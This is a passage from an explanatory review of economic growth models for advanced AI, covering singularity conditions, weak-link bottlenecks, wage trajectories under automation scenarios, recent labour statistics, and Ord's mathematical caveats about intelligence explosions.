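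That range is less precise than it looks, because it depends on how Hanson joined the curves. When he added four exponentials, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. A 1998 message announcing *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave one month to four years, and he later settled on about a month on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His preferred model also implied that the new mode should have arrived by 1976 or 1996.

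Hanson's curves fit the data better than a single accelerating curve. They missed by 1.7 per cent on average, against 10 per cent for the single curve, which also reached infinity in 2004. But economists infer ancient output from guesses about population, and Hanson had only two jumps between human economies to learn from. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubted that fancy mathematics offers more insight than a verbal debate when the data are so bad. Even the recent record is open to dispute. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, find that productivity rises by similar amounts each year rather than by similar percentages, in which case its growth rate should keep falling. History shows that growth can speed up by large factors, but predicting whether it will do so again requires an explanation of what would cause it.

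### When output can buy workers

AI could make growth explode by restoring Kremer's loop. An economy can turn extra output into extra machines within a few years, whereas people take decades to raise, and parents may not want more children. Once machines can do people's work, the economy can accumulate labour in the same way it accumulates capital.

Today capital alone runs into diminishing returns, because each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. Suppose capital earns a share α of all income and technology improves by g per cent a year. Better technology raises output, and people invest part of the gain in more capital, which raises output again by α times the first gain, then by α² times, and so on. These gains add up to 1/(1−α) times the first, so output per person grows in the long run at g/(1−α) per cent a year. American productivity rose about 1.2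 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023.

| Capital's share of income | Long-run growth of output per person |
|---|---|
| 35 per cent (the average since 1950) | 1.8 per cent a year |
| 50 per cent | 2.4 |
| 75 per cent | 4.8 |
| 90 per cent | 12 |
| 95 per cent | 24 |

Automation moves the economy down this table, and the formula breaks down at 100 per cent automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) works out what happens at that point and on the way to it. It distinguishes a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a finite date (a finite-time singularity).

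A Type I explosion follows if machines do every task in producing goods while technology keeps improving. Output is then A·K, where K is the stock of machines and A is what each unit of them produces in a year. Output grows at the growth rate of A, plus the investment share times A, minus depreciation. With A at 0.4, about what capital produces now, and rising 1.2 per cent a year, an investment share of 20 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent, growth starts at 1.2 + 8 − 5 = 4.2 per cent a year. It reaches 12 per cent after 58 years, when A has doubled, and 28 per cent after another 58. If the machines were cheap enough to produce their own cost every year, growth would start at 16 per cent. The effect of full automation on growth therefore depends heavily on the price of the robots and chips.

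A Type II explosion can follow if machines do all the research. Aghion and colleagues find a singularity whenever β, which measures how much harder ideas become to find, is below 1. But Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3.1 for the American economy. At that value, if people still produced all the goods, output in the model would rise by roughly the same amount each year at best, so its percentage growth rate would fall. In their review of the field, the economists Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

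Complete automation isn't always necessary. Suppose tasks can replace one another fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. In the simplest version, a singularity then requires

share of research tasks automated > β × share of goods tasks not automated

Aghion and colleagues give an example in which half of research tasks and half of production tasks are automated and β is one half, which easily meets the condition for explosive growth. With β at 3.1, the condition is much harder to meet. If the automated share is the same in research and production, machines must do about 76 per cent of tasks in both. If machines do all the research, they must still do about 68 per cent of production tasks. These shares include tasks machines already do.

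### Weak links

An elasticity of 1 is a generous assumption. If it is below 1, the slowest tasks, which economists call weak links, limit total output. A restaurant that automates its bookings still can't serve more meals than its cooks can make. In AI research, experiments might be the weak link.

When the elasticity is one half, output behaves like average speed over a journey with several stages, and each task's share of spending corresponds to its stage's share of the travel time. Making one task infinitely productive reduces the time for its stage to zero. If the task accounts for 2 per cent of spending, 98 per cent of the time remains and output rises by about 2 per cent. If it accounts for 50 per cent, output doubles. In general, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the task's share of spending and σ is the elasticity.

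| Share of spending made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 per cent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The 2 per cent row roughly corresponds to the software industry, and the one-third row to what the economy pays for work that people could do at a computer. Jones and Tonetti (2026) make these comparisons in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and take 0.3 as their main value for σ. With that value, infinite amounts of free thinking would make the economy less than a fifth richer. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

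The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so it leaves out any work done by the people who used to do the thinking. If they all moved to the remaining human work and were as good at it as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 per cent at the same σ. That is still a one-time gain, far from an explosion. Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is below 1, automating a fixed share of tasks never produces a singularity, however large the share. Labour can keep about two-thirds of income while machines take over nearly every task, because the few tasks left to people become so expensive.

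### What past automation did

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation had contributed to growth. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines performed. In American private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

Automating a task adds nothing to productivity on the day it happens, because a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of task. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth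 up to 2023. The tasks that were not automated would have held output back.

The estimate is new and unsettled. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed around half of growth to automation, and the March draft includes a warning that its numbers may change. The numbers also depend on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the finding nearly disappears.

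Still, the result counters a common argument against explosive growth. Jones writes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity and computers spread, so sceptics expect AI to make little difference. But if Jones and Tonetti are right, growth stayed at 2 per cent only because automation continued, and faster automation should mean faster growth.

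### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then model automation that reinforces itself. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger output pays for more research. They run the model at two speeds.

In the slower run, machines everywhere improve as they have in private business since 1950. Growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than without the acceleration. In the faster run, the whole economy automates like the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. If some tasks always need people, growth never explodes and eventually falls back to half a per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

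A short formula shows why the runs differ so much. Let x be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually explodes if

(0.5 + x/(1−σ)) / 3

is above 1. With σ at 0.3, the private-business figure of 1.7 per cent a year gives almost exactly 1, and the computer industry's 4 per cent gives 2. So the ordinary pace of automation already puts the economy close to the threshold, and modest changes in the inputs decide which side it falls on. Raising σ to 0.5 with the other figures unchanged would lift the private-business result to 1.3. Even above the threshold, the explosion waits until machines have taken over the last weak links, which takes about 40 years in the faster run.

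The main dispute is whether growth of 4 per cent a year is really a fast case. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones allows. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each group takes weak links, but the pace of automation matters at least as much. For AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* implied that better software alone was cutting the human share of tasks by about two-thirds a year, more than 25 times the computer industry's rate. Those were well-defined tasks done on a computer, and plumbing and nursing should automate far more slowly. But if computer work were automated within a few years and physical work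 over a decade or two, growth would be far higher than even in the faster run.

### Loops across sectors

Jones and Tonetti use one stock of ideas for the whole economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) instead model research in separate sectors that improve each other. Better software lets the same chips do more work, including research on chips, and better chips run more AI, including AI that writes software. Both raise output in the rest of the economy, and the extra output pays for more chips and research.

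Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth alone can therefore do so together. Suppose 1 per cent more AI labour eventually produces 0.5 per cent better software, 0.3 per cent better chips and enough income to buy 0.3 per cent more chips. Each loop returns less than 1 per cent, but together they return 1.1 per cent more AI labour, so growth accelerates.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13 per cent of workers' tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in the production of final goods.

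Thirteen per cent is far below the 76 per cent above, mostly because of chips. Transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If AI does 13 per cent of chip research, 1 per cent more AI labour eventually gives about 5 × 0.13 = 0.65 per cent better chips. That is nearly two-thirds of what an explosion needs, without counting any gains from software or income. The calculation assumes that chips keep improving as they did in the past.

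In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, and get a singularity within six years. Like the 13 per cent figure, this result assumes an elasticity of 1, so weak links can't hold growth back. They believe such bottlenecks are important, but argue that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks fast enough, so the question is again how fast automation proceeds. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might not show it for decades.

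The loops differ in speed as well as strength. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip designs about 65 per cent, and the production of more chips about 80 per cent. Chip production is the most likely to sustain acceleration, but it is slower because it requires new factories.

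### Signs of an approaching singularity

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus asked what signs of a coming singularity would appear in economic statistics. He thought a singularity depended mainly on whether information and computing can replace other inputs. If they can, the share of spending that goes to computing should rise even as computing gets cheaper. Capital's share of income should climb towards 100 per cent, the capital stock should grow faster than output, and productivity growth should speed up. He found that most of these signs were missing and concluded that a singularity was not near.

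According to Jones and Tonetti's more recent figures, the share of American income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing became cheaper faster than people found new uses for it, as one would expect if it complements other work. Capital's share of income did rise, as it would before a growth explosion, from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, but at that pace it would take about another 150 years to reach 100.

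These tests would give little warning of a fast change. Most of the figures predate the AI boom, and spending on computers may well be rising as a share of income now. A rise would not prove much, since the same share rose for a few years in the late 1990s and then fell. In Jones and Tonetti's slower run, the future that ends in an explosion and the one that ends in near-stagnation look the same for 75 years.

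### What else might stop it

The weak-links objection is the most mathematically developed, but economists raise several others. One is that machines can build more machines but can't produce more land or other fixed resources. If those resources earned 10 per cent of income in a fully automated economy, growth would settle at 12 per cent a year, as in the earlier table, instead of continuing to rise. That would rule out a singularity, but the economy would still double every six years.

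People may also prefer human teachers, priests or athletes however good the machines become, and no technology can remove that weak link. But with σ at 0.5, an economy that spent 5 per cent of its money on work only people could do might still grow twentyfold before that work stopped it growing further (see the 95 per cent row of the weak-links table).

Law and the time it takes to build things are more likely to matter early on. Governments could forbid AI in medicine or construction, or take years to approve power stations. If some countries gained a great deal from automation, others would be tempted to follow, so a restriction would probably have to be international to last. Ord gives the time each round takes as a reason to doubt a true singularity, and this matters even more here than in software because factories take years to build.

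Output on Earth can't grow to infinity because the energy supply is limited. The Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much power from sunlight as people now use. If energy use grew 30 per cent a year, in step with output, it would reach that ceiling in about 33 years. Better efficiency would delay that date, but waste heat would cause problems well before energy use reached the ceiling. Even so, the energy limit would not prevent two or three decades of growth far faster than any country has sustained.

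## Wages and output on the way to AGI

Output could grow explosively while most people became poorer, because most people live on their wages, and wages depend on how much employers still need human work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) traces output and wages together through several possible futures.

Korinek and Suh break work into small "atomistic" tasks. Teaching an economics class, for example, includes planning the lecture, recalling the theories and reading the students' faces. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the amount of computation a machine needs to do the task. Adding up a column of numbers needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a great deal, although people do it without thinking. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially as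 computing improves.

New occupations don't add new tasks in this model. A prompt engineer defines goals, writes instructions, and reads and judges the results, all of which people did before AI existed. So new jobs protect workers only if they include tasks that are still too complex for machines.

### Why wages rise and then collapse

Automation pushes wages in two directions. Machines take over tasks at which people were in short supply, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, a machine is exactly as good as a worker at any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which makes the remaining human tasks weak links. If machines can do a fraction Φ of tasks, output per worker Y and the wage w are

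Y = 1 / (Φ²/10 + (1−Φ)²)

w = Y²·(1−Φ)²

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Income from each machine | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 91 |
| 70 per cent | 7.2 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 65 |
| 80 per cent | 9.6 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 38 |
| 90 per cent | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 11 |
| 91 per cent or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9 |

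The wage peaks when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks. By 90 per cent, workers are almost as plentiful in the few tasks left to them as machines are in the rest, so employers no longer pay extra for people. From about 91 per cent, some workers go back to doing the same tasks as machines, and the wage equals the cost of using a machine for the same work. Automating the last 9 per cent of tasks therefore has no further effect on wages.

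More machines would postpone the fall in wages. With 100 machines per worker by the time machines could do 90 per cent of tasks, the wage would be 30 instead of 1.2. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

### The scenarios

Korinek and Suh start their main simulations with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks and workers receiving 66 per cent of income. They took their two dates for AGI from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) gives a probability of more than 10 per cent to business as usual and to each of the two AGI dates.

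| Scenario | What it assumes | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Human tasks have no maximum complexity; machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining ones a year | Grows about 2 per cent a year | Grow at about the same rate |
| AGI in 20 years | Complexity has a maximum; machines take over an equal number of tasks each year until none remain | Growth reaches 18 per cent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
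| AGI in 5 years | The same, four times as fast | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Grows throughout | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
| Scarce resources | Business as usual, plus a fixed resource that earns 10 per cent of income | Eventually stagnates | Peak after about 10 years and reach the machine level by year 25 |
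| Automated research | Machines also improve technology | Becomes infinite soon after year 10 | Rise ever faster |

In the two AGI scenarios, the wage ends up about 64 per cent below its starting level and stays there, while output grows by 18 per cent a year.

Unlimited complexity does not guarantee good wages, because machines could still take over tasks too quickly. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, long-run wage growth depends on the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year:

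| Share taken over each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent a year |
| 5 per cent | 10 |
| 9 per cent | 18 |
| 12 per cent | 12 |
| 15 per cent | 6 |
| More than 18 per cent | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation helps workers up to a rate of 9 per cent, because the economy can build machines quickly enough to use it. Above that rate, wages grow more slowly than output and labour's share shrinks towards zero. The paper gives the limit of labour's share as one, which is inconsistent with its own growth rates. The thresholds depend on how productive machines are. If a unit of capital produced 0.4 units of output a year instead of the assumed 0.5, the thresholds would fall from 9 and 18 per cent to 6.5 and 13 per cent.

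Wages collapse even in the business-as-usual scenario if production depends on resources that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. Each extra machine then adds less output than the one before, so people eventually stop adding machines while automation continues. Workers end up earning what a machine earns, which is less than before because the machines have to share the scarce resource.

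Automating research pushes wages up. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker never earns less than a machine produces, so technology that makes every machine more productive also raises the lowest wage a worker can earn. Wages can soar even as labour's share of income shrinks. They assume an elasticity of 1 here, which lets growth explode long before machines can do everything. They think that automated research would probably raise living standards quickly and that scarce resources would eventually limit the gains, but they don't model the two together.

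### Cheaper machines and uneven jobs

In the AGI scenarios, wages collapse once and then stay level because a machine always costs the same to make. Hanson's earlier *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* instead assumes that computers keep getting cheaper. While computers are too expensive to replace people, they mostly make human work more valuable, and wages rise. Once machine intelligence is cheap enough to compete with people, employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs, so wages fall as fast as computer prices.

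Under Hanson's cautious assumptions, computer prices halve every two years. Once machines can replace workers, growth in world output rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, while wages halve every two years and may fall below what a person needs to live on. Machines could go from doing a quarter of all kinds of job to three-quarters in four years. This assumes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job near the top of the range of jobs as in one near the bottom, and that output per person is already growing by 22 per cent a year.

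A small preference for being served by humans would reverse the result for wages. If jobs done only by people kept 5 per cent of income, output would still double every 27 months, and wages would rise with output per person. Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion about what they call nostalgic jobs, such as those of priests and judges, which society may reserve for people. They also suspect that robots might become hard to tell from humans, which would make it difficult to act on such a preference.

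The effect on wages therefore depends heavily on whether machines get cheaper or more productive, and better AI would probably make them both. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that full automation would certainly cut labour's share of income but could either raise or lower wages.

Jones applies the rise and fall of wages to individual occupations. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and automating three-quarters of someone's tasks can make the rest more valuable. Self-driving cars could do everything an Uber driver does, so drivers' pay would fall. Different workers' wages could therefore peak many years apart.

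In a model Jones built with Tonetti, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero if a few tasks always need people, because machines become so plentiful that nearly all income goes to the people doing those tasks. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share rises to 100 per cent. It can also stay near 37 per cent indefinitely while growth accelerates.

The published version of Jones's essay has encouraged calm. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by an editor at the journal that printed the essay, presents the claim in its own title as the main message. Jones adds that a change that takes 30 years instead of five can still be enormous, and that people should use those years to prepare.

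### What an intelligence explosion would change

An intelligence explosion would affect workers mainly by speeding up automation. In the simulations, the safe pace of automation is below 18 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year. Tadepalli's estimate for AI research was about two-thirds of the remaining tasks a year. If office work were automated at even half that speed, office workers would depend on new machines or better technology to raise wages unusually fast.

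A software intelligence explosion could also make AI capable of many jobs before there were enough chips for it to do them. Korinek and Suh consider such a case, in which machines suddenly become able to do a large batch of tasks. People keep their jobs at first. Wages then fall as more chips are built and machines replace people, and start to rise again after machines have taken over the whole batch. Until then, the owners of chips earn very high returns. The speed of chip production would thus partly determine how long workers had to adjust, however quickly the software improved.

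Who owns the machines matters as much as how fast automation happens, but the simulations assume a single household that owns all the machines and does all the work. That household gains from automation even when its wage collapses. Real households own different numbers of machines. In the example with ten machines per worker, moving from the 70 per cent row to full automation cuts the wage from 4.7 to 1.0 and raises the income from each machine from 0.25 to 1.0. A worker needs to own about 4.9 machines, roughly half the average, to break even. Someone who owns none loses nearly four-fifths of their income, while total output rises by about 50 per cent.

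Ownership could come through shares, pensions or taxes. Jones points out that rich countries already redistribute a lot and would have far more to redistribute, though he expects a hard transition. Governments could also slow automation down. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government seeking the fastest wage growth would wait until year 14 of the 20-year scenario, then hold automation to a steady pace. Wages would keep growing, but the lost output, small at first, would eventually reach almost everything the economy could have produced. Taxing the owners of machines looks much better, provided that governments can do it when workers have lost their bargaining power.

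There would be little time for either policy. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, which is less time than many people spend training for a profession. Even in the scenario where wages recover after a burst of automation, they stay depressed for most of a decade. The people with the most training could lose the most. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs, and they think it is very hard to know which occupations will do well.

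### The record so far

None of this is visible in the broad statistics yet. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 90 per cent of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 per cent saw no effect on productivity. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent, or about 1.75 million jobs. American employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 per cent.

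Executives know their own firms, but they can't foresee the jobs that new firms will create or what customers will do with the money they save when prices fall. They answered about a year ago, before the strongest systems of 2026 existed. Economists' forecasts vary even more. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add at most 0.66 per cent to American productivity over a decade, and another that it could add 1.5 percentage points a year. The two estimates use different measures of productivity.

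Studies of particular groups also have conflicting results. One cited by Yotzov and colleagues found that AI had cut the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16 per cent in the most exposed occupations. Another found almost no effect on pay or employment in Denmark up to 2024. A working paper described on ProMarket found that American industries more exposed to generative AI had gains in output, jobs and wages between 2017 and 2024. Those gains began well before ChatGPT was released, so AI chatbots can't have caused all of them.

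American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and hourly pay was only 3 per cent higher than a year earlier, the smallest rise in almost six years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Yet unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year before, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026) reports that job openings were the highest in more than two years, mostly in white-collar industries such as finance, and layoffs were the lowest since mid-2024.

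Low unemployment is less reassuring than usual because about a million people left the labour force over the year. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) mentions retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons, but neither can be confirmed from the official figures. Construction firms and factories are hiring because of the AI boom, while some companies use AI to do work that people did before. The figures are good evidence that demand for workers hasn't collapsed so far, but they don't help much in predicting what comes next.

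Rising wages are consistent with nearly every scenario, because wages can rise first even in those that end in collapse. New technology also takes time to change how firms work. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the data, as they did in earlier technological revolutions. In the survey, the executives who used AI spent only about an hour and a half a week on it.

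The scenarios differ from the start in how fast machines take over tasks. In the first year, machines take over about 0.4 per cent of all tasks under business as usual, 2 per cent if AGI is 20 years away and 8 per cent if it is five years away. The estimates that Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT imply about 0.4 per cent a year between 2000 and 2023, which matches business as usual. But the estimates end just as chatbots were becoming popular, and employment statistics can't be used to extend them, because a radiologist who hands half the job to a machine still counts as one employed radiologist.

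Labour's share of income might be an earlier warning sign than wages. In the example, it falls from 91 to 65 per cent while the wage is still rising. In American private business it fell by about nine points between 2000 and 2023, but mostly before generative AI existed. A further steep fall would be a reason to worry. A steady share would not rule out rapid automation, since in one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios the share hardly moves while growth accelerates.

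## What growth models cannot tell us about AGI

Every scenario for growth and wages depends on the equations chosen for the model, and much depends on choices that look like technical details. Most of the numbers in those equations describe a world in which people did the research, and nobody has yet seen machines as able as people take it over. A model can fit that world and still mislead about one in which machines do the research.

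### The shape of the equation

Most models of self-improving AI use the power law the subject began with, in which all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that other equations allow growth faster than exponential without a singularity.

A quantity reaches a singularity, meaning it becomes infinite at a definite date, if the times it takes to pass through all higher levels add up to a finite total. The time a small gain takes is the size of the gain divided by the speed of growth at that level. If a quantity A starts at 1 and grows at a speed of A² a year, the first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so A becomes infinite after one year.

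Now suppose A starts at 10 and grows at a speed of 0.2·A·ln(A), a version of Ord's main counterexample. The first tenfold gain takes 3.5 years, and the next three take 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1 years. Each gain takes less time than the last, but the times shrink so slowly that their total has no limit, so A stays finite at every date.

A forecaster who fitted the usual power law to this growth would keep making the same mistake. The power law gives the time left as

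1 / (growth rate × (elasticity − 1))

where the elasticity is that of the speed with respect to A. Both quantities are measurable at any moment.

| Year | Level of A | Growth rate, per cent a year | Elasticity | Singularity forecast for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 46 | 1.43 | year 5 |
| 5.5 | 1,000 | 138 | 1.14 | year 10.5 |
| 9 | a million | 276 | 1.07 | year 14 |
| 12.4 | a trillion | 553 | 1.04 | year 17.4 |

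The singularity is always five years away, although every measurement is correct.

Ord suggests that research might follow such an equation if each AI researcher learns a little from all the others, so that each one's output rises with the logarithm of their number. He admits that this is a narrow case, and that research could stop following the equation if ideas became even slightly harder to find. He later found that Kurzweil had preferred the same equation in 2003, because it was hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

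The same caution applies to his example of monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent. If the pattern continued, the capability would be about 310 times larger after a year and 80 million times larger after two, but there would be no singularity. Whether one is coming depends on the whole future course of growth, which can't be inferred from three months of data. Ord counts an elasticity above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion.

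In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how many new ideas an observer would need to see to distinguish steady exponential growth from one particular explosion, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. They assumed that the observer sees every idea as it arrives and knows the starting pace. If each idea improves AI by 1 per cent, their formula implies that the observer needs about 130 ideas, by which point about two-fifths of the expected time to the singularity has passed. If each idea doubles AI's efficiency, eight or nine are enough, but about nine-tenths of the time has passed by then. Real observers see papers and product launches, which are a much poorer record.

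### The time each loop takes

In continuous equations, each gain starts helping at once. In practice, somebody has to have an idea, test it and train a model with it before the new model can help with the next idea. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. It might be seconds when an AI rewrites its own instructions and tools, months when it improves the main training of the next model, and decades when it has to design a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

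A process that gains a finite amount at each step can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many steps fit in before it. If every loop takes at least a day, at most 366 fit into a year, however large the gain from each. Ord proves that a finite-time singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of the loops add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. If the first loop takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is two years. Loops of one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

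Even enormous gains per loop can't produce a singularity if the loops shorten too slowly. Ord gives two examples, and the figures here assume that the first loop takes a year. In one, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A passes through 2, 8 and 2,048 and reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years, but there is no singularity. In the other, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches a singularity after about a century, but halfway there A has risen only about 70-fold. The absence of a singularity is therefore not reassuring by itself.

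Li and colleagues get a similar result by adding a fixed delay to Jones's equation, so that an improvement enlarges the AI workforce only after developers have put it to use. Any fixed delay removes the singularity, however high the returns to research. With a delay of three months and returns of about 1.39, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system that had improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold improvement about six months later and a trillionfold improvement about six months after that. Their proof requires all the feedback to pass through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system that can also improve itself instantly.

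Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects an explosion to have phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, the loops get shorter and the growth rate climbs.
3. The loops reach their shortest possible length, and growth is exponential again, at a machine's pace.
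4. The room for improvement runs out and the curve levels off.

An example shows the first three. Suppose each loop raises capability by 20 per cent. The first loop takes a year, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month.

| Loops finished | Months elapsed | Length of the next loop, in months | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
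| 6 | 56 | 6.4 | 3 |
| 12 | 86 | 3.4 | 9 |
| 18 | 102 | 1.8 | 27 |
| 24 | 110 | 1 | 80 |
| 33 | 119 | 1 | 410 |

Without the one-month minimum, the loops would total 120 months, and modelled capability would then become infinite. With it, capability at that date is about 410 times the starting level and grows almost ninefold a year, compared with 20 per cent in the first year. The two versions are identical for the first 110 months, so no one could distinguish them using nine years of data.

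The theorem leaves an explosion in Good's sense possible, but Ord doubts one will happen, for reasons that go beyond generation times. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, with some stress on "probably".

### Where progress would stop

In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find but never run out, so technology rises for ever, even if ever more slowly. The equation assumes this for mathematical convenience. On a fixed stock of chips, there must be a limit to how much software can improve, because only a finite number of different programs can run on them.

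Ord lists several limits that could stop progress far below that one. Neural networks may be much worse than the best possible algorithm. Training data may hold too little about some subjects, especially things people know but rarely write down. The first AI system might be a poor starting point. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Two explosions that began with different systems might therefore end at very different levels, which would undermine the idea that superintelligence is a single endpoint.

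Early growth data reveal almost nothing about how high the ceiling is. On the usual S-shaped curve, a system at 1 per cent of its ceiling grows only 1 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not fit such a curve to its results because small differences in the data would produce very different limits. Davidson and Houlden's estimate shows how uncertain the limit is for software, which they think could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten, a range whose top is ten billion times its bottom.

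### A scale for intelligence

The shape of all these curves depends on the scale used, since the same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another, as with chess ratings. Ord sees no agreed way to say which is the natural description. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system that gained skills only by using more data and chips would not count as more intelligent.

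If a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. Elo ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the choice between rating chess programs by Elo or by odds doesn't affect whether there is a singularity. But it can affect whether growth is faster than exponential, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows faster than any exponential may not itself grow that fast.

The conclusion about a singularity fails when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. For example, an AI that gets 10 per cent of some kind of task wrong and improves by two percentage points a month would make no errors after five months, if it kept improving at that rate.

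| Month | Tasks it gets wrong | Average number of tasks for each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 per cent | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The error rate falls steadily, while the last column grows by 25 per cent, then 33, 50 and 100, and then reaches infinity. Ord compares this with the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

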